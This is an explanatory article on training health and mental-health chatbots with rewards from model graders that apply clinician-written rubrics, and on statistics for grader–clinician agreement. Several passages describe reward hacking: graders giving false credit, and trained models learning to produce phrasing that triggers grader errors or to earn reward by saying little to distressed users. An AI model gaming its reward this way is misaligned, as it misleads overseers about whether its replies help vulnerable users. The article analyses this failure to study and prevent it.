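# Model graders with clinician-written rubrics as a wellbeing signal for training chatbots

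## How clinicians' written criteria become a training reward

A model grader is a language model that scores the replies of another language model. In health and mental-health work, it usually scores them against a rubric, a written list of criteria, often weighted, for what a good reply contains and what it must avoid. One criterion might be "asks directly about suicidal thoughts". Clinicians write the rubric or supply the judgements behind it, and the grader applies it to far more conversations than clinicians could read. Researchers also call the grader a judge, a verifier or an autorater.

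Developers first built such graders to test chatbots. They now also use the scores as a reward, a number that training adjusts the chatbot to increase. This use is recent. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still described case-by-case rubrics as largely unexplored in this kind of training.

A company that runs a chatbot sees the text of a conversation but almost nothing of the user's life. It cannot observe whether the user slept better that night or rang a friend the following week. A clinician's opinion of the reply is the closest available substitute for that information, and a grader that imitates the clinician's opinion costs less.

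### What expert time costs

In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that expert annotation remains the gold standard for judging clinical text but is slow and expensive. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) quantify this expense in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, a study of Hyperscribe, Canvas Medical's software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts entries for the patient's record. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics for 823 cases, two per case. The cases came from primary care, psychiatry, oncology and behavioural health, and 87 were synthetic.

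For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes from different versions of the software, and labelled the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote the weighted criteria, typically five. To test the rubric, the researchers had the grader score the best and worst notes three times each, and accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score.

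The rubrics took 919 hours of work over five months. At $100 an hour, Shah and colleagues calculate an average of 17.7 minutes, or $29.50, for each of the 3,108 accepted rubrics. Only 1,646 of those went into the final benchmark, and counting only them raises the average to about 33 minutes and $56. OpenAI's model o3 wrote one rubric per case for about $0.02 each, or $14 for the whole set. With the rubrics written, the researchers could collect over 216,000 scores for seven versions of the software without asking a clinician to read another note.

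On the median rubric, the clinician's preferred note scored 82.9% higher than the rejected one. Part of that gap is built in, because the acceptance test removed rubrics that failed to separate the two notes. Of the 5,797 rubrics that experienced clinicians wrote, 3,060 passed. That is a good reason to run the test, since a grader could not reliably reproduce the clinicians' rankings from the rest.

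Shah and colleagues did not run that test on the model-written rubrics. They compared how the model's and clinicians' rubrics ranked ten notes per case, using Kendall's tau, which runs from -1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For the first four versions of the software, two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other (median tau 0.47 to 0.57) better than either agreed with the model's (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three versions, the clinicians' rubrics agreed better with the model's (0.42 to 0.46) than with each other (0.38 to 0.43).

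Some of this is a ceiling effect, as the researchers acknowledge. The median note's score had risen from about 84% to about 95%, which left little difference between notes to rank. They credit the rest to better model-written rubrics, but that looks doubtful because they count only one such rubric per case, all from o3, and it was the notes that changed between versions. Canvas Medical paid for the study and employs or contracts four of its authors. The cost figures are solid enough, but the finding that a two-cent rubric can replace a thirty-dollar one is much less certain.

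### From clinical notes to conversation

A grader can check a clinical note against the transcript, for example to see whether the note includes a new drug dose. A reply to a frightened person has no such record to check against, and much of its quality depends on tone, timing and what the person says next. Clinicians in the Hyperscribe study named patients' emotional content as one of the hardest things to turn into criteria, and it is most of what a rubric for supportive conversation has to cover. That study also used only positive weights, so a note could lose marks only by leaving something out. A conversation rubric needs criteria for things the chatbot must not do.

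The economics carry over, and so does the practice of testing a rubric against replies that its author has already ranked. The claim that cheap rubrics work as well as expensive ones needs its own evidence, and Gunjal and colleagues supply some. They used HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 conversations and test it on 1,000 others. The model scored 34.8% after training on the physicians' rubrics. It scored 35.9% with rubrics that a language model had written using a reference answer, and 32.0% with rubrics written without one. When the grader simply marked each reply out of ten, with no rubric, the trained model scored 23.9%.

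A one-point gap is too small to show whether people or models write better criteria. The drop to 32.0% is more informative, because it shows that a model can write criteria but writes worse ones when it hasn't been shown a good answer. In their main comparisons, Gunjal and colleagues used the same inexpensive model, GPT-4o-mini, as the grader in both training and evaluation, so any quirk of that grader could have raised scores in both. HealthBench conversations are also mostly requests for medical information and advice, which are much closer to conversations about distress than chart entries are, but still quite different from them.

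### The pipeline, step by step

Clinicians first decide what good and bad replies look like. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes detailed guides, called taxonomies, that set out the features of sensitive conversations and the desired and undesired responses. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed over several months. Some wrote ideal replies, while others rated the safety of replies from different models or gave general guidance.

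Someone then has to turn those judgements into criteria. Gunjal and colleagues say a rubric should be based on expert guidance, cover common errors as well as strengths, give important matters more weight than minor ones, and contain criteria that each make sense on their own. They need to because a grader is often given one criterion at a time. It can tell from the text whether a response "asks directly about suicidal thoughts", but it would have to supply its own standard to judge whether a response "handles risk appropriately".

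Writing a new rubric for every conversation is the main expense, so developers have looked for ways to avoid it. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) grouped physicians' criteria from HealthBench by meaning, had domain experts revise the groups, and ended with 29 reusable criteria. A model selects the relevant ones for each new conversation. Models trained this way performed nearly as well as models trained on case-by-case rubrics. The selection step seems to matter, because Gunjal and colleagues found that applying one generic list to every prompt trained a worse model than case-specific criteria did. Yang and colleagues say their method spreads the cost of expert supervision over more conversations but does not remove the need for it.

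Projects closer to emotional support often use a shorter process. *Kardia-R1* (2025), an emotional-support model, gets part of its reward from a grader that scores every reply on five fixed criteria, including empathy and relevance to the person's emotional need. *MOCC-R1* (2026), a counselling model, takes its clinical content from a published instrument, the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale. One grader uses criteria based on the scale to decide whether a dialogue calls for no action, a safety assessment or immediate support, and another checks whether the reply matches that decision. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models built the rubric data and a language model graded the replies. A method described as "rubric-based" may therefore use a rubric that no clinician wrote, so readers have to check who wrote it.

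Next, clinicians label a sample of replies by hand, and the developers compare the grader's marks with theirs. This can reveal systematic biases. Li and colleagues list several that recur in the medical literature: graders may favour longer answers, overrate fluent but weak reasoning, or prefer the output of models related to themselves. Hiding which model wrote a reply and controlling for length both help. The sample is an imperfect check, since the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

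A grader that passes is then used to score a large number of replies. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the grader receives the conversation and the reply and returns a yes or no for each criterion, with a short justification. The main medical training set of Gunjal and colleagues has about 20,000 prompts with 7 to 20 criteria each, and the model in training writes 16 replies to every prompt. If the grader judged each criterion separately, one pass through the set would take roughly two to six million decisions.

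The last step is reinforcement learning, which makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring replies. Most of the projects above use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to improve mathematical reasoning. The chatbot writes several replies to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes replies with positive results more likely and replies with negative results less likely, while a penalty keeps the chatbot from moving too far from its starting point.

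Training on conversations with many turns also requires a simulated user, because the user's next message depends on what the chatbot just wrote. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) had a language model play the patient, let the model being trained conduct the whole interview, and gave the finished transcript to a grader with a clinical rubric. They then trained the model with GRPO, using the grader's scores as the reward.

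### The reward formula

In its general form, as in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), a rubric reward is a weighted sum of the scores on the separate criteria. The details differ between projects, and they matter more than one might expect. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that handles both desired and undesired behaviour:

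$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, positive for something the reply should do and negative for something it should not. The grader sets $g_k$ to 1 if it decides that the criterion holds and to 0 otherwise. The numerator adds the weights of the desired criteria that the reply meets to the absolute weights of the undesired ones that it avoids. The denominator is the sum of all the absolute weights, so the reward lies between 0 and 1.

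Suppose a user writes that they prefer the chatbot to people. The situation is real enough: OpenAI published a model reply to almost exactly this message, in which the chatbot thanks the user, makes clear that it does not want to replace human company, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. A small rubric for such a reply, invented here for illustration, could have four criteria:

- acknowledges the feeling (+5)
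- encourages human contact (+5)
- asks an open question (+3)
- presents itself as a replacement for friends (-7)

The absolute values of the weights add up to 20. Reply A acknowledges the feeling, asks an open question, does not address human contact, and does not present itself as a replacement for it. It earns 5 + 3 + 7 = 15 points, a reward of 0.75. Reply B does all three desirable things but also tells the user that, with a chatbot like this one, they hardly need friends. It earns 13 points, a reward of 0.65.

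Suppose the grader mistakenly counts the phrase "people can be hard work" in Reply A as encouragement of human contact. This is a false credit, a criterion that the grader marks as met but a better judge would reject, and it raises Reply A's score from 0.75 to 1.0. On medical prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini gave false credit in about 10% of its decisions and the larger GPT-OSS-120B in just under 5%, using the majority vote of three stronger models as the reference.

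Other formulas rank the same replies differently. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on decision support for hospital doctors, divides the points earned by the positive points only, subtracts for violations, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues weight every selected criterion equally, adding one for each good thing done, subtracting one for each bad thing, and dividing by the number of criteria. The table applies all three formulas to the example and to some further replies.

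| Reply | Absolute-weight formula | *CLR-voyance* | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three good criteria, no violation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| A: acknowledges, asks a question, no violation | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| B: all three good criteria, one violation | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Bland: meets nothing, no violation | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmful: meets nothing, one violation | 0.00 | 0.00 | -0.25 |

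With equal weights, A and B tie, so training would not favor the reply that leaves the user's friendships alone. The *CLR-voyance* formula gives A and B clearly different scores but gives a bland reply and a harmful one the same minimum score. The absolute-weight formula gives all five replies different scores, but a bland reply gets 0.35 just for doing nothing wrong. The choice of formula therefore determines how much a chatbot gains by saying very little to a distressed user. Every weight was positive in the data Mahmoud and colleagues trained on, so their experiments did not test the part of their formula that rewards a reply for avoiding penalized behavior.

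GRPO then scores each reply relative to the others in its group. If the first four replies in the table form one group, their rewards are 1.00, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.35, with a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.23. The best reply gets a training signal of +1.34, Reply A +0.27, Reply B -0.16 and the bland one -1.45. With the false credit, Reply A's signal rises to +0.92 and the best reply's falls to the same value, so training reinforces skipping human contact as strongly as encouraging it.

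If every reply in the group gets the same reward, the signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *RePO* (2025) attributes this to prompts that are too easy or too hard and to models whose replies have become similar. For the same reason, the heart-disease project recommends partial credit over pass or fail, because a rubric with several criteria usually leaves some spread between replies. A rubric that nearly every reply fully satisfies is of little use for training, even if it is clinically sound.

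### Testing, monitoring and reward

The same grader can serve three purposes, and its errors have different effects in each. Before release, developers run old and new versions of a chatbot on a fixed set of difficult conversations and compare the scores. A grader that is slightly too generous to both versions will still usually score the better one higher. After release, developers can run the grader on samples of real traffic to see how often replies fall short. This is harder because conversations that involve psychosis or suicidal planning are very rare. OpenAI compares finding them to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

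A grader used as a training reward changes the behavior it measures. A grading mistake that would only add noise to a test becomes an incentive, and over thousands of updates the model can learn to produce the kind of sentence that triggers it. OpenAI says that its taxonomies help both to teach the model and to track its performance before and after deployment. That account does not disclose whether graders' scores themselves served as a training reward, which would carry different risks from teaching the model with the taxonomies in other ways. A developer who uses the same rubric and grader for both training and evaluation also loses an independent check. Yang and colleagues avoided half of this problem, the shared rubric, by training on their 29 general criteria and evaluating on the separate rubrics that physicians had written for each conversation.

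### What must hold for a higher reward to help anyone

The reward reflects benefit to users only if the grader scores replies as clinicians would, the rubric captures what makes a reply good, and good replies benefit the people who receive them.

In the example above, the rubric was fine, but the grader gave a mediocre reply credit it hadn't earned, so the mark didn't reflect the clinicians' judgment. Developers can look for this failure by having stronger graders or clinicians mark the same replies with the same rubric and counting how often their marks differ from the original grader's.

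A better grader can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. Suppose the user in the example had mentioned that their closest friend died last month. A reply that warmly suggests calling a friend meets the criterion on human contact, and any competent grader, human or model, would have to mark it as met. Mahmoud and colleagues look for such gaps by asking strong graders to judge the replies again without the rubric. In their medical and science experiments, graders with the rubric preferred the trained model and graders without it preferred the original, which suggests that training improved the qualities the rubric listed at the expense of ones it left out.

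Both of these checks cover only the text, so they can't show whether the reply helped the user. A reply that a panel of psychiatrists rates highly may leave a lonely person feeling managed, or comfortable enough with the chatbot to put off calling anyone. In Schmidgall and colleagues' human evaluation, psychiatrists played the patients and other psychiatrists scored the transcripts. The researchers explicitly claim only competence in controlled settings, not outcomes, safety or efficacy in real care. Evidence of whether replies help has to come from users themselves, over a period longer than one conversation.

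## How agreement is measured, and how far clinicians agree with one another

When a clinician and a grader mark the same replies, their agreement can look excellent on one statistic and poor on another, so it helps to know how each one works.

### One hundred replies, marked twice

Suppose a clinician and a grader each mark the same 100 replies as pass or fail, where a fail means the reply could harm the user. The numbers are invented, but having more passes than fails is realistic, because most replies from a modern chatbot are harmless.

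| | Clinician passes | Clinician fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 88 | 6 | 94 |
| Grader fails | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of replies that the clinician and the grader mark the same way. Here both passed 88 of the 100 replies and both failed 2, so they agreed on 90%. This is the easiest measure to understand but also the most misleading. The grader missed six of the eight replies that the clinician failed, yet agreement is high because both passed most of the replies. A grader that passed every reply would have scored 92%.

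Cohen's kappa tries to subtract the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own pass rate but assigned marks at random. The grader passes 94% of replies and the clinician 92%, so by chance they would both pass 86.5% of replies and both fail 0.5%, which makes $p_e$ 0.87. The observed agreement is about 3 percentage points higher, out of a possible 13, so kappa is 0.23.

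Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of raters and with missing marks. The researcher can also decide how far apart two marks are, so that a 1 and a 5 count as a worse mismatch than a 4 and a 5. With two raters and pass-or-fail marks, alpha is close to kappa, and in this example it is 0.24.

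Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. It pools the two raters' marks, which gives a fail rate $q$ of 7%, and sets the chance term at $2q(1-q)$, or 0.13. This gives an AC1 of 0.89, which most readers would call excellent, though they would call the kappa for the same 100 replies poor.

### Which chance correction to believe

Statisticians have argued about this for decades. The case for AC1 starts from the kappa paradox, in which kappa can be close to zero although the raters almost always agree, because nearly all items fall into one category. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) describe three evaluators who classified 57 clinical trials by whether researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Agreement was 0.842, kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881. They call the AC1 value plausible and suggest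 that AC1 might always be the appropriate choice.

But the paper's own counts show little agreement on which trials were "community" trials. One evaluator never used the label, while the other two used it four and six times. The agreement figure implies that those two gave it to the same trial exactly once. If the purpose was to find the community trials, a coefficient near zero describes the result better than one near 0.9.

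Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, point out that AC1 can be positive even when raters mark independently. If two raters each failed a random 7% of replies, they would agree on 87% of all replies, with a kappa of zero and an AC1 of 0.85. This is a serious defect in a measure used to evaluate graders meant to catch rare harmful replies.

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) explains Gwet's objection that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the marks, as though raters had given every one of them at random. The article also quotes the reply of Kraemer and colleagues that high reliability is very hard to achieve on any measure when the subjects are nearly all alike. On that view, a low kappa partly reflects the sample. If only eight replies in 100 are bad, the sample has few cases that test whether the grader can tell bad from good.

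Verbal labels for these numbers add little. The most common set, from Landis and Koch, calls 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reports that Landis and Koch acknowledged the boundaries were arbitrary. Landis and Koch also drew them up for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1 because the two coefficients are not comparable.

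### What happens when failures are rare

Macro F1 is common in work on HealthBench. For each mark, F1 is twice the number of replies on which both raters gave that mark, divided by the total number of times either rater gave it. In the example, F1 is 4/14, or 0.29, for fails and 176/186, or 0.95, for passes. Macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.62. It weights the rare mark and the common one equally, which makes it harder to inflate than percent agreement, but 0.62 alone doesn't show that the grader does very well on passes and badly on fails.

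The table below compares the grader in the example with one that passes every reply. The last column shows results for the original grader, with the same error rates, on a sample in which half the replies are failures.

| | Grader in the example | Grader that passes everything | Same grader, half the replies are failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 92% | 60% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
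| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.24 | -0.04 | 0.10 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Macro F1 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Clinician's failures caught | 25% | 0% | 25% |

Percent agreement and AC1 are both higher for the useless grader than for the poor one. Both also fall sharply when the same grader is tested on a different sample, so a developer could raise either figure just by testing on easier conversations. Kappa is steadier here, though the paradox shows that it can change a lot with the sample in other cases.

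The agreement statistics don't distinguish false alarms from misses. If the ten disagreements were all false alarms, the grader would fail the same two replies as the clinician and ten more. Agreement, AC1, alpha and macro F1 would not change, and kappa would rise slightly, to 0.26. That grader would catch every failure but waste some of a reviewer's time. If the ten disagreements were all misses, the figures would be the same as with all false alarms, but the grader would have missed ten of the clinician's twelve failures.

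For a rare and serious kind of failure, the useful numbers are therefore the share of the failures the clinician marked that the grader also catches (sensitivity, or recall) and the share of the failures the grader marked that the clinician confirms. In the example these are 25% and 33%. Some studies report them. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which validated a safety test called VERA-MH, different graders caught between 77.4% and 84.9% of the conversations that clinicians rated as having high potential for harm.

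A catch rate measured on only a few failures is imprecise. If a grader catches two of eight failures, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 3% to 65%. At a failure rate of 8%, a developer who wanted 100 failures to test on would need clinicians to read about 1,250 replies. Deliberately selecting likely failures reduces the reading, and is sensible as long as nobody presents the resulting agreement rate as the rate for ordinary traffic.

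*MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of how models behave as counsellors, has the opposite imbalance. Two experts and a grader judged whether replies in 100 dialogues were harmful. Depending on the reference used, the grader agreed with the experts 77.9% to 86.8% of the time and caught 91.5% to 95.2% of the harmful replies, but kappa was only 0.327 to 0.387. The dialogues came from a set built around seven categories of harm, so harmful replies were probably the majority, and a grader inclined to call everything harmful would also have caught nearly all of them. The kappa does not support *MHSafeEval*'s description of the result as strong alignment.

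Developers often pool the decisions on a rubric's separate criteria, which complicates measuring agreement. Menzner and Leidner show that adding labels nobody would ever apply inflates agreement without making raters any more reliable on the labels that matter. If a grader and a clinician agree 70% of the time on a rubric's four criteria, adding sixteen criteria that practically never apply raises pooled agreement to 94%. How much chance correction helps depends on the coefficient. A pooled kappa-type coefficient gives little weight to criteria that are nearly always or nearly never met, while AC1 gives them extra weight. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main statistic in advance and reporting agreement on each label separately, for positive and negative marks.

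### Marks on a scale

Many studies ask for a score from 1 to 5 instead of a yes or no. Exact matches are then less common, so researchers often report adjacent agreement, the share of replies on which two raters' scores differ by at most one point. High adjacent agreement is easy to reach on a five-point scale. Two people who picked scores at random, with equal probability, would come within one point of each other 52% of the time. If a clinician uses only 3, 4 and 5, a grader that always answers 4 will have 100% adjacent agreement with that clinician.

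The intraclass correlation, or ICC, asks how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{replies}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{replies}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The middle term in the denominator is the variation that arises because some raters are stricter than others. The version with this term measures whether raters score alike, while the version without it measures only whether they rank replies alike. Papers do not always make clear which one they used. Suppose a clinician gives four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a grader gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ranking version is 1.0, as is an ordinary correlation coefficient. The scoring version is 0.77, which counts as excellent under a common guideline, although the clinician and the grader never gave the same score.

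Which version matters depends on the use. Under GRPO, training compares each reply only with others to the same prompt, so a grader that scores all of them one point too high does no harm. But a developer who blocks release when too many replies score below 3 needs the scores themselves to be right.

Li and colleagues report agreement and correlation with experts separately in their review of graders in health care. Among the studies they could compare, the median was 0.83 for percent agreement (13 studies), 0.78 for kappa (10 studies) and 0.69 for correlation (13 studies). These medians come from different studies of different tasks, so they don't show that graders match experts' scores better than they match experts' rankings. One study in the set had an agreement rate of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

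The ICC can be very low even among specialists. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages. After spending 90 minutes together learning the rubric and discussing practice ratings, the psychiatrists scored every reply on eight factors without knowing which model had written it. The single-rater ICC, which here counts differences in strictness as disagreement, ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" to 0.295 for "active listening". Under the guideline the researchers use, anything below 0.40 is poor.

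Averaging several raters gives a steadier score, and a standard formula predicts by how much:

$$\mathrm{ICC}_k = \frac{k \cdot \mathrm{ICC}}{1 + (k-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}$$

For all factors together, the single-rater reliability was 0.269, which rises to 0.525 for the average of three psychiatrists. By the same formula, nine psychiatrists would be needed to reach 0.75, the threshold for "excellent", and 32 for the boundaries factor alone. Another nine or 32 psychiatrists would then produce similar averages, but that would not show that the averages are a good standard for judging a reply.

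On boundaries, Krippendorff's alpha was -0.203. Jafari and colleagues describe this as disagreement worse than chance and say that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low. The raters need not have ranked the replies in opposite orders, because a steady gap between their scores is enough to push alpha below zero. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while another spread their scores over 3, 4 and 5. Alpha compares how much raters differ on the same reply with how much scores differ across the whole pool, where many pairs of scores come from the same rater. If one rater always gave 2 and another always gave 4, alpha would be about -1, even though neither had ranked any reply above another.

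### Where physicians disagree about medical replies

The largest body of evidence on clinicians' disagreement comes from HealthBench, whose data include 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) re-analysed these judgements in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* to find out where the disagreement comes from. They count each combination of conversation, reply and criterion as one case, which gives 29,511 cases across 34 criteria. In 94.1% of the cases, exactly two physicians gave a verdict.

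The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and overall they judged criteria to be met 77.0% of the time. From these two figures, we can estimate a kappa of about 0.37 and a macro F1 of about 0.68 for a pair of physicians. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, used as the grader, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' marks, which is slightly above the estimate for two physicians, although it might look mediocre on its own.

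Borgohain and Mariathas then split the variation in the marks by source. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of it, so very few physicians were consistently lenient or strict. Removing the marks of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, since some criteria are harder to meet. The researchers attribute the remaining 81.8% to individual cases.

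The statistical model has no separate term for the case, so the 81.8% left over includes both disagreement between clinicians and real differences between replies, some of which meet a criterion while others don't. For yes-or-no marks, the variation due to disagreement within a case is half the disagreement rate. This comes to roughly 60% of the total, leaving about 20% for real differences between replies. Disagreement is still by far the largest part.

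Researchers looked more directly at what explains disagreement between physicians. The criterion being judged accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of it. The medical specialty of the question made little difference. None of 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties was significant after correction. Physicians judging questions in what seemed to be their own field disagreed just as often, although the researchers had to guess each physician's field from the cases that physician had marked. A program given the length and wording of each case was barely better than chance at predicting which cases physicians would disagree on, and one given a numerical representation of the full text was no better than chance. Developers therefore can't yet use software to identify contested cases from the text beforehand.

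Two things did predict disagreement. One was the quality of the reply. Physicians disagreed on only 1.9% of cases involving replies that nearly everyone passed, against 38.5% for replies that met fewer than half of their criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas describe an inverted U, with agreement on clearly good and clearly bad replies and most dispute over borderline ones. Part of this pattern comes from their method. They measured quality with the same marks that define disagreement, so evenly divided marks produce both a middling quality score and the most disagreement. When they recalculated quality without the marks in question, it still predicted disagreement but explained only about 3% of the variation.

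Physicians also disagreed more when information was missing. A separate group of physicians had already labelled 8,526 cases by the kind of uncertainty in the conversation. The disagreement rate was 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain. Where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, the rate was 28.0%, and the odds of a dispute were 2.55 times as high as with no uncertainty (95% interval 2.13 to 3.06).

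Real medical uncertainty makes no difference to how often physicians disagree, probably because they can agree that the evidence is unsettled and agree on whether the reply says so. They have a harder time agreeing about a patient whose age, history and symptoms they each have to assume. This suggests that test conversations that give these details would produce fewer disputes, though perhaps not many fewer, since the labels explained only 3.4% of the variation.

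Much of the rest could come from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. No physician marked the same HealthBench case twice, so there is no way to tell a settled opinion from a decision that might have gone the other way on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists shown the same borderline breast biopsies a second time repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time.

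### Disagreements of principle

Clinicians who rate conversations about distress nearly always lack context, because they see a few messages but not the person's face, history or family. One psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues said that raters have to picture the person receiving the reply and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

Interviews after the ratings showed that the psychiatrists disagreed in ways that more context would not remove. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and was the most lenient overall. Another cared most about empathy and practical next steps, reasoning that a safe but cold reply makes people close the chat. A third wanted cultural context and gave a high mark for boundaries only when the chatbot stated outright that it was an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if a reply did not claim to be therapy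 and suggested professional help. The first gave 170 replies a 4 for boundaries, and the third gave 163 of those a 2.

This differs sharply from HealthBench, where individual strictness hardly mattered. The two studies differ in nearly every respect, including the kind of conversation and the number of raters, so the comparison can't show why. One plausible reason is the rating format. A five-point scale for "boundaries" lets each psychiatrist use their own definition. The third psychiatrist's rule, written as a yes-or-no criterion, would be "states that it is an AI and not a professional", and all three could probably have marked that the same way. They would still have disagreed about whether it belonged in the rubric and how many points it deserved. Narrow criteria move that disagreement from marking responses to writing the rubric, where a developer can see it.

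Jafari and colleagues also found that disagreement was greatest on the most dangerous subjects. On average, a psychiatrist's score differed from the mean of the three by about 0.60 points for replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and by 0.46 for replies about ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but modest on a five-point scale. The study shows that experts can disagree this much after training together, but it can't show how often they do because it had only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States.

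### What "as good as a clinician" means

A grader can agree with clinicians more often than clinicians agree with one another, although developers often compare the two figures and call the second a ceiling. Suppose 80% of all clinicians would pass a certain reply. Two clinicians picked at random would agree on it 68% of the time. A grader that passes it would agree with a random clinician 80% of the time, because it always gives the most common opinion and individual clinicians sometimes don't. The grader's agreement is still limited, since it can't agree with both of two clinicians who contradict each other.

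A grader that agrees with clinicians more often than they agree with each other does not necessarily have better judgement. In one study, a panel of models reached an ICC of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the difference to the models being more consistent.

A grader can agree with clinicians as often as they agree with each other, even if it contradicts some judgments they share. Suppose two clinicians agree on 78 of 100 replies, about the rate in HealthBench. On each of the other 22, any grader matches exactly one clinician, which adds 11 points to its average agreement with the two. To reach 78%, it needs to match them on only 67 of the 78 replies they agree about, so it can contradict both on the other 11.

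A third clinician would also disagree with the first two on 11 replies on average, so the figure isn't unfair. But it matters which replies those are. The third clinician's disagreements would probably be over close calls on which the first two happened to agree, whereas a grader's could include a reply that every psychiatrist would fail, without changing the agreement rate. It therefore makes sense to report a grader's results separately for replies on which the clinicians were unanimous, as Borgohain and Mariathas also suggest. The same goes for OpenAI's expert raters, who agreed with one another only about three-quarters of the time.

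Measured agreement also depends on which clinicians count as the reference. Li and colleagues report that one grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%. Matching at least one expert is a very easy test, because when marks are pass or fail and the panel is split, either mark will match someone on the panel.

### Whose marks count as correct

When several clinicians have marked the same reply, a developer has to decide what to compare the grader with and, later, what the grader should reward. Developers usually take a majority vote, or an average if the marks are scores. Both are easy to compute and work well if the clinicians apply the same standard and make occasional slips. A majority vote needs at least three clinicians, which rules it out for nearly all of HealthBench. If the clinicians apply different standards, the average may be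 a score that none of them would give, like a 3 for a reply that one psychiatrist gave a 4 and another a 2.

A majority vote also treats missing a harmful reply as no worse than failing a harmless one. The rule for combining marks can change the results a lot. On HealthBench's figures, a single physician marks a criterion unmet 23% of the time. That share would rise to about 34% if an unmet mark from either of two physicians were enough, and fall to about 12% if both had to mark it unmet. For a criterion such as "does not describe a method of suicide", many developers would want one objection to be enough, even though that would mean more false alarms.

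Clinicians traditionally resolve disagreements by discussing them until they reach consensus. This is slow, but it catches cases where a clinician overlooked a sentence or where two clinicians had pictured different patients. The HealthBench finding about missing context suggests that at least some disputes are of this sort. Jafari and colleagues are sceptical of consensus because their psychiatrists had already practised together and still disagreed, and longer discussion might only teach a group to conform. They also argue that agreement on boundaries would require one psychiatrist to give up a defensible view of what the chatbot is for. This argument rests on interviews, as they did not try having the psychiatrists settle their differences. It is convincing for boundaries, but less so for relevance or correctness, where the psychiatrists' average scores were much closer together.

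The remaining option is to record the spread of opinion, for instance that three of five clinicians failed a reply, and why. Borgohain and Mariathas note that a benchmark could then separate models that were wrong from models that agreed with the minority. Jafari and colleagues would go further and have clinicians state their approach before they begin, so that each mark can be read with the clinician's outlook in mind. They would also treat strong disagreement as a reason for the chatbot to be more cautious or for a person to review the reply. All this requires more clinicians per reply, because two, the number used for most of HealthBench, can only agree or split evenly.

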